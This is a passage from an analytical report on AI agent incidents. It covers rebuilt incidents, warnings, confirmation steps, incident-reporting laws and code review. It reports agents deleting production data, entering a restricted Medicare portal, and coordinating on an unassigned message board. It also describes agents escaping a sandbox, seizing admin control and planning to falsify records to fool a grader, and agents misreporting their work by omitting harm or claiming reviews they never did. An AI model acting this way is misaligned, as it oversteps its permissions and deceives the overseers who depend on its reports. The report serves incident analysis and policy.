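The choice of model still matters. DeepSeek's overall rate was nearly twice GPT-5.6-luna's, and the 2 percent figure applies only to five fairly similar models. On 63 of the rebuilds, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models. That comparison leaves out 30 rebuilds in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

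### Where the 89 percent comes from

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of its rebuilds, according to the preprint's headline result. A rebuild counts toward this figure if one incident session ends in harm, and the figure combines three groups.

| Outcome | Rebuilds | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five main models caused harm | 57 | 53% |
| Only an older or weaker model caused harm | 23 | 21% |
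| A model caused harm after changes to the rebuild | 16 | 15% |
| No model caused harm | 12 | 11% |

The second group includes the cryptocurrency agent that sent about $441,000 by mistake. None of the main models repeated that error, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did. This suggests the report describes a plausible mistake that current models no longer make. It is another reason not to dismiss the choice of model.

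For the third group, the team read the transcripts, changed the rebuild and tried again. In three cases, the agent only needed more turns to reach the harmful step. In eight, the rebuild needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as an interface that automatically loads images in the agent's replies. The team made the same changes to the controls to keep the comparison fair, but repeated attempts raise the number of successes.

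The 89 percent figure therefore means that most reports describe something at least one model can do in at least one reasonable version of the events. The 53 percent figure is a better measure of the chance that a current model repeats a known incident. Thirty percent of the rebuilds met the stricter statistical standard.

### The message board and the Medicare portal

One rebuild tested how the agents in the Hugging Face break-in began to cooperate. It left out the break-in itself, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. Seventy agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers, and half of them could not finish because another agent had the key they needed. A line in their configuration listed a shared message board that nobody had told them to use.

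Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first after 62 seconds. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the line instead listed a read-only copy of a software archive. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

In another run, the prompt forbade agents to message other workers, but this did not stop 39 of the 50 agents without a key from posting on the board. The run cannot show that the ban made things worse, because its prompt also had a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack. The cooperation failed because no agent with a key ever opened the board.

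The Medicare rebuild gave a clearer result. The five models entered the restricted part of a statistics portal in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. They used a sign-in saved in the browser, whereas OpenAI told the Australian government that its agent had found a vulnerability. The rebuild therefore tests a similar decision, to go past a barrier while collecting statistics, but with a different method of entry.

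### Warnings that name the consequence

Wang and colleagues then looked for changes that would stop the harm. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Before any change, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of these sessions.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
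| Note that states only the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| User's message restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method is available | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the successful note was a warning that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with such notes. The neutral note was the same length, so the improvement came from the warning's content.

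Restating the rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience with repeated warnings. A rule against changes does not specify that running a test counts as a change. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, an earlier tool output contained evidence of the hazard, but the agent never named it as a danger before acting.

The team also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the same model choose again, five times without changes and five times with each of several edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. Removing the request for the step, or the pressure to take it, worked in 63 sessions. A warning worked in 53, whether it came early or late, and repeating the rule worked in 32. In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the step even with a warning right before it, and 37 of those sessions used Gemini or DeepSeek.

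*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a related method to find the cause of a failed run. It replaces one of the agent's actions, lets the run continue, and compares the result with a placebo run in which the agent repeats its original action. This can identify the step that went wrong, while the edits in ROGUE-AI show what information or request led to it.

Warnings are harder to use in practice than in an experiment. Anyone who knows enough to warn that the tests erase live data could separate the databases instead. Automatic warnings are more promising. At DataTalks.Club, for example, a program could have turned Terraform's list of planned deletions into a sentence such as "this will delete the live course database" and shown it to the agent.

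### Confirmation works if the user pays attention

In some sessions, a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions and approved only those requested in the task. Each of the five models ran 27 of these sessions, and none caused harm. Requiring confirmation also reduced the number of tasks completed, but less consistently.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with confirmation |
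|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Only GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share with confirmation, probably because it stopped to wait or the user refused a step the task needed. Confirmation did not necessarily help the other four, since the two columns cover different sets of rebuilds.

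The simulated user is also unusually good at reviewing the agent's requests, because it isn't subject to fatigue and can identify which actions the task requires. Real users are a weaker safeguard, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, such as a command to run a script with no description of what the script would do.

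More approval prompts could make this worse. Earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears. Experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some were supervising it by interrupting instead of approving each action.

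Whether users get an approval request at all also varies. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source programs that run agents, and found that whether anyone has to approve an action depends mostly on the program's default behaviour. Stricter defaults would close most of the gap, but would also lead to more requests or refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user can undo the action, and that actions that are hard to reverse require extra confirmation. That would direct users' attention to commands like the one that deleted PocketOS's disk and away from routine edits.

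### Incidents that would not recur

Of the 12 rebuilds that never produced harm, seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems. These seven include the cloud versions of Amazon's Kiro outage and the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. In both cases the public knows roughly what the agent did, but not everything it had read beforehand. Anyone rebuilding the incident has to guess at the conversation and tool outputs that made deletion look sensible, and a wrong guess can leave out what caused the mistake.

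A failed rebuild is poor evidence that a report is false, because the rebuild may use a different model from the one in the incident or lack one misleading error message. Of the other five failures, three came from AI companies' own evaluations and two were prompt injections that the models refused to follow.

The main results all come from one simple program for running agents, so the team also tested two products that developers use. They tried Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten rebuilt incidents involving destructive actions, with approval requests switched off. In only one of the ten did either product cause harm, and both did so in every run of it.

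In that rebuild, the user's documents are in Apple's iCloud, and the computer holds only empty placeholders for them. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder, treats them as complete files and deletes the originals. Neither product repeated the Replit deletion in any of its three sessions.

This result is a reason for caution in applying the harm rates to commercial products, but it does not show that the products are safer. The same two models caused harm almost as rarely in the team's simple program, in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 of 30 in each product. The ten rebuilt incidents seem to have been fairly easy for these models.

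### What an incident report needs to contain

Reports rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions, the program that ran it, or the conversation and tool outputs before the harmful action. METR had difficulty grading incidents from public documents because many of them contain very little detail.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to make a similar list for attacks on agents. They also distinguish the independence an agent has by design from the independence it had during the incident. For the Kiro outage, only the agent's default level of independence is public.

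Together, these lists and the failed rebuilds suggest that a report should include at least the following.

| Information | Question it answers | Case where the public lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and agent program | Does the same setup still make the mistake? | Meta's forum post |
| Standing instructions and full conversation | What had people asked for or forbidden? | Replit |
| Tool outputs before the action | Was there any sign of the hazard? | Replit's apparently empty database |
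| Command, target and result | What did the agent actually do? | Amazon's Kiro outage |
| Credentials, their permissions and how the agent got them | Would least privilege have stopped it? | The role in the Kiro outage |
| Approval settings during the session | Did a confirmation step exist, and did it work? | PocketOS |

Companies cannot publish all of this, because logs may contain passwords, customers' data or trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that the report contain redacted logs and the exact version. The company would keep the complete record, including the state of each tool before and after the incident, for investigators.

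That record may not last long. When Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The developer who discovered a $2,400 cloud bill after six months would have needed his own copy. Pustozerova and colleagues also want logs that can't be altered without detection, since an agent or an attacker might try to change them.

### Why the agent's own account cannot fill the gaps

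Asking the agent may not recover the missing details. In the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, the closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions (57 percent) and 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49 (37 percent).

Some of these omissions may be honest, since an agent that runs a test without realising that the test wipes live data has nothing to report. That explanation doesn't apply to OverclaimBench, a benchmark described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). Agents are told to review a set of files, and the benchmark then checks which ones they opened. All the files fit within the models' limits, and a file counts as opened if the agent read a single distinctive line of it.

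Across 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent's final response was misleading: it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. About 55 percent of all runs ended with a misleading response. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so a user who trusted the claim would have overlooked real problems.

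Ordinary work produces similar errors, though less often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after being challenged, the most common fault was overstating success. One agent said it had ensured that a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. The developer found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

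Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session log. On 419 reports it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when it was only asked to look for false claims. A company could use such a detector to check an agent's account before putting it in a postmortem, if it had kept the session log.

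## Who must report, to whom and how soon

Almost every incident described so far became public because somebody chose to publish an account or leaked one. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents, but legislators were mostly thinking of deaths, disasters and failures of critical infrastructure. When an agent deletes a company's database, the incident normally falls well below the legal thresholds for reporting.

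### What the AI laws require

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally August 2026, in practice probably December 2027 |
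| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it and whose models pose "systemic risk" | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
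| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 1 January 2027 |

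In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Article 73 covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or keeping a water supply safe. It does not normally cover a general coding agent. The provider, roughly the company that developed the system and sells it, must report as soon as it finds a likely link between the system and the harm, so the deadlines in the table are outer limits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept the deadlines but changed who receives some reports. A company that made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it now generally reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

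The starting date is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026. The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it may formally apply already, but it can have little effect until companies have to treat their systems as high-risk. The Commission also missed the law's August 2025 deadline for its guidance. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still lists the guidance among the documents the Commission would develop in 2026.

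The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets the deadlines for these reports, shown in the table, and adds a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to any of its models that are capable enough.

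The US laws cover frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Like the California and Illinois laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
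- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack by an agent therefore qualifies only if harm on that scale was foreseeable. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader's guide, gives the same threshold for California.

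Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed a weaker rule, with California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report that began only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators cut the deadline to 72 hours and added the words about reasonable belief. Those words may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company can spend weeks establishing what an agent did, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found.

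Summaries of these laws can mislead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says incident reporting in Illinois starts in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that date to published safety frameworks and outside audits. Its reporting section has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act, a year earlier. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control among the events to report, but omits the condition that somebody must have died or been injured.

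The penalties are modest. New York and Illinois can fine developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but these fines do not apply to them.

### Three incidents under these rules

| Incident | AI law | Data-breach or cybersecurity law |
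|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database | No report | Normally none in the US, but possibly a report if European privacy law applied |
| Meta's data exposure | Probably no report | Possibly a report under European privacy law |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Arguable in both California and the EU | Possibly a report, but by Hugging Face and not OpenAI |

**PocketOS** lost its production data for about two days. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system in the EU, and nobody was hurt. New York's definition of property includes intangible property, so a database could count, but the loss would have to be part of a billion-dollar catastrophe. PocketOS itself would have no duty to report under any of the three state laws because it does not develop frontier models.

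If an agent deletes a car rental company's bookings, the company might have to report the loss in the EU but not in the US. US state data-breach laws generally apply when somebody obtains personal information without permission, and deleting a database doesn't give the data to anyone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), accidental loss or destruction of personal data is also a breach. A company must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

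**Meta** exposed sensitive company and user data to employees not authorised to see it. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's trigger for infringing fundamental rights might cover a serious privacy violation, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the in-house agent does not appear to have been one. The GDPR fits better because unauthorised access by a company's own staff can be a breach. Whether Meta had to notify anyone depends on how likely the exposure was to harm users. Its statement that "no user data was mishandled" reads like an argument that it did not have to. Even if no notification was required, the GDPR requires a company to keep an internal record of the breach, which a regulator can demand to see.

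The **Hugging Face** break-in is the only one of the three that plausibly triggers a reporting requirement under an AI law. California's law was already in force, and its provision on deception is the most relevant. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and planned ways to falsify their records. They were taking a hacking test, which is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the law's exception for evaluations might not apply. But the agents mostly meant to fool an automatic grader, and it is debatable whether they demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. If the requirement took effect on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role, a report was due by 4 August. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

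If New York's rule had been in force, the reporting period might have started much earlier. On 4 and 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, its report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

In the EU, the code would normally require a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the AI Act does not apply to testing a model before it goes on the market, and only one of the two models involved was already on sale. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase that seems to refer to planned trials. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to a laboratory test that reached the real world by accident.

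Hugging Face may have had reporting duties of its own. If the stolen datasets contained personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline applied to it as the company holding the data. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS-2 Directive, requires many cloud and online services to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes a plan to avoid overlap, under which companies in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights.

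None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. OpenAI waited 29 days to email Services Australia that an agent had entered the agency's Medicare portal, and even New York's 72-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to notify the agency. Breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know anything had happened.

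### Voluntary channels

Most agent incidents therefore reach the public through voluntary reports. Company postmortems contain the most detail, but each company decides whether to write one and what to leave out. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone but cannot require anyone to provide logs.

AI companies also have a private channel for warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing privately can be faster than publishing, and it suits details that would help an attacker. But organizations outside the forum, such as PocketOS and Services Australia, would receive a warning only if a member passed it on.

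The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It does not require companies to report incidents. An auditor with access to logs might find an incident that staff had missed, and a board committee might ask why nobody had told the victim, but the company would still decide whether to disclose it.

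### How aviation learns about near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

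The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by setting up a confidential reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot who has descended too early, for example, sends NASA a form describing what happened. Expert analysts read it and may call the pilot for details. They warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards without naming the pilot. NASA then removes identifying information and returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped to show when it arrived. The rest can go into a public database.

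The stamped slip gives the pilot a reason to report. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days. It also agrees not to use the report itself for enforcement. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines and pilots must still report accidents under other rules.

ASRS is good at finding hazards, but Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA itself, the reports cannot be used to measure how often something happens or to establish a stable trend.

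Although the most important conditions that make ASRS work are missing for AI agents, some others already exist. Many companies use the same few models and hosting services, so many others can learn from one company's near miss. California, New York and Illinois must also accept reports from the public.

In both Illinois and New York, reports can reach an official who can sue the developer for penalties. In Illinois, developers report directly to the Attorney General. In New York, the office that receives reports may forward them to the Attorney General. Neither law guarantees leniency to a company that reports promptly.

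Individuals also have little protection. The Illinois law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. An engineer who reported stopping an agent just before it wiped a customer's database would be disclosing neither. California's law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation at all, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Yet contractors like Irregular, whose tests were involved in incidents at several laboratories, can be the first to see a problem that affects more than one client.

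Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because a report about 700 agents sharing a message board could come from very few companies, whereas a report about a premature descent could come from thousands of pilots. Routine failures, such as a deletion command run on the wrong database, would be much easier to anonymise, and small companies could learn most from them.

### The case for compulsory reporting

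A duty to report operational incidents, including both failures in ordinary use and catastrophes, could stop some failures from recurring. For example, Railway's API had deleted another customer's production volume eleven days before it deleted PocketOS's. A prompt public warning might have led Crane to remove his token or keep a backup elsewhere. But the earlier customer did not mention an agent, so a law limited to AI incidents might not have covered that deletion. A duty based on the damage, such as the permanent loss of customers' data, would have covered both deletions.

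Compulsory reporting would also help people and organizations that had no say in using the agent and cannot negotiate for disclosure in a contract. The people who arrived to collect rental cars had not chosen Cursor and Railway, as Crane had, and Services Australia did not choose to take part in OpenAI's evaluation.

A rule that sets a report's contents in advance makes it harder for companies to publish only what suits them. Amazon, for example, kept its postmortem of the Kiro outage private, and Replit never fully explained its deletion incident.

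The current state laws are a weak model for such a rule because their forms require very little information. A developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but not the logs and tool information that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. The EU's rule is better in this respect. After a serious incident, a provider must investigate, cooperate with the authorities, and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. The AI Office can also order companies to keep relevant data for the systems it supervises.

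*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Somebody also has to analyse individual incidents and look for patterns across them. California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from public records laws and will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Because the reporting thresholds are so high, California's summaries could be almost empty. Even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions of the underlying reports (CalMatters, 2025).

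### The case against it

Companies' main objection is legal liability. Anyone suing over the damage could use a detailed report in which the company admits that its agent had too many permissions. An exemption from public records requests does not necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its copy. Lawyers will therefore advise clients to write as little as possible, which defeats the purpose of reporting. Lawmakers could borrow from aviation and bar the report as evidence while leaving the logs available to the courts. Victims could still prove their case, and engineers could write more freely.

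Reporting a flaw before it is fixed also creates a security risk. If a report on the Medicare portal had been filed before Services Australia fixed the flaw, any thief who obtained it would have learned how to get in. Confidential filing and delayed publication reduce this risk, although a central store of unpatched flaws would itself be a tempting target. The risk is a good reason to delay public disclosure, but not to delay telling the victim, who needs the details to fix the flaw.

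A third worry is that minor reports would bury the serious ones. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance counts system downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Under Article 73, a malfunction must be reported only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so most downtime would not qualify. Without that condition, there would be too many reports to manage. After AI models had filtered the bug reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, people still had to read hundreds.

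A sensible reporting threshold would fall between a minor bug and a billion-dollar disaster. For example, the rule could require a company to report when its agent enters or changes an outside organisation's system without permission, or when customers lose data or a service for more than a day. That would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and PocketOS, as well as Anthropic's four incidents. It would have excluded the brief failures that developers fix every day and Meta's exposure, which privacy law already addresses.

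Reporting can penalise candid companies, because readers may conclude that a quieter competitor is safer. A duty that applied to everyone would reduce this problem, but only among companies that look for incidents. Under every law in the table, the deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old logs. A competitor that never searched its logs would have nothing to report and could truthfully say it had met every deadline. To remove that advantage, a reporting law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs long enough for someone to check them.

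## How fast agents are deployed and how far safety practice has come

Reporting rules work only if companies notice what their agents do. Large companies use agents much more widely than they did a year ago. The best evidence on supervision comes from code review at one well-studied company, where people now check a smaller share of the changes. Much less is public about the safeguards missing in the incidents described so far, such as limits on permissions.

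### How many companies use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among those at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 percent.

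In the survey, scaling comes after experiments and pilots, so these shares leave out companies that are only trying agents. McKinsey defines an agent broadly, as any AI system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, which could mean sorting invoices or changing a live database. A narrower question about coding agents is more relevant here, and 31 percent of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling those. That figure does not show how many of the agents can access production systems.

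A company also counts towards the 40 percent if it uses agents widely in a single department. Across companies of all sizes, 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 10 percent in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if adoption appears to be growing rapidly. But it also reports a finding unfavourable to that business, that only 37 percent of respondents saw any effect of AI on their organisation's profits, about the same as the year before.

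In the same survey, 32 percent said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with coding agents. A supplier normally tests and repairs the software it sells. A company that builds its own has to do that work itself, and may have few people who know how.

Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that Amazon's goal is for 80 percent of developers to use AI-assisted coding at least weekly. This goal measures only whether developers use AI, so one who accepts a single suggested line in a week counts the same as one who lets an agent change servers all week.

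### One company doubles its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis.

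It reached the target in the tenth month.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

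Combined with this growth, a moderate drop in the share of pull requests reviewed by humans led to about nine times as many unreviewed pull requests. On these figures, about 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65 on the same basis, but the total number of pull requests rose much faster.

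He and colleagues are cautious about how much of the growth they credit to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. When they compare each developer with colleagues in the same month, the estimated gain falls from 2.09 times to about 1.5 times. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only 12 percent, which could be chance. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

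### What a stable revert rate can show

Reverts, in which engineers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Engineers often revert a change because it broke something, so reverts should have become more common if lighter review had let through many more bad changes. He and colleagues take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but write that they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

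That caution is justified. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to a change, so dormant faults are not counted. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, and customers experience the number of failures. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Bug fixes rose the most, 2.6-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had just introduced. However, in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature.

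The merge rate is harder to interpret. It fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because drafts had become easier to produce. Merging is also weaker evidence of quality when fewer people look at the code first.

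The study has no data on outages, but *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites an analysis that does. The company Faros AI studied about 22,000 developers and found that production incidents per pull request more than tripled, rising by 242.7 percent, on teams that had adopted AI heavily. Incidents are a more direct measure of harm than reverts. But teams that adopt AI heavily may also be building newer and less stable products, and a large percentage rise can come from a small starting number. Amazon says it has seen no higher error rate with AI tools, but it has not published the numbers behind that claim.

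The agents that deleted databases at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS acted directly on live systems without a pull request, so better code review would not have stopped them, and a revert would not have restored the data. The review figures are still relevant because they show how quickly people run out of attention when AI gives them more to check, and a confirmation step depends on the same attention.

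### Review in open-source projects

The figures for public code are less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the study period, at least 17 percent of pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. The true share is higher because much AI use leaves no trace.

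Among pull requests without traces of AI assistance, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 percent, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. The review rate was below 30 percent for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so habit probably explains part of the difference.

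*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in its sample of open-source projects, most pull requests made by a person and an AI tool closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own any of the code they were changing. Projects approved this AI-assisted work faster when it came from people with little ownership than when it came from core members, whereas for code written without AI, outsiders waited longer than insiders.

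Some of these may have been small changes that needed little checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge, after the researchers accounted for the author and the size of the change. The two results may differ because a company's reviewers know who wrote the code and will have to maintain it with that person.

### Did four in five companies have outages from AI code?

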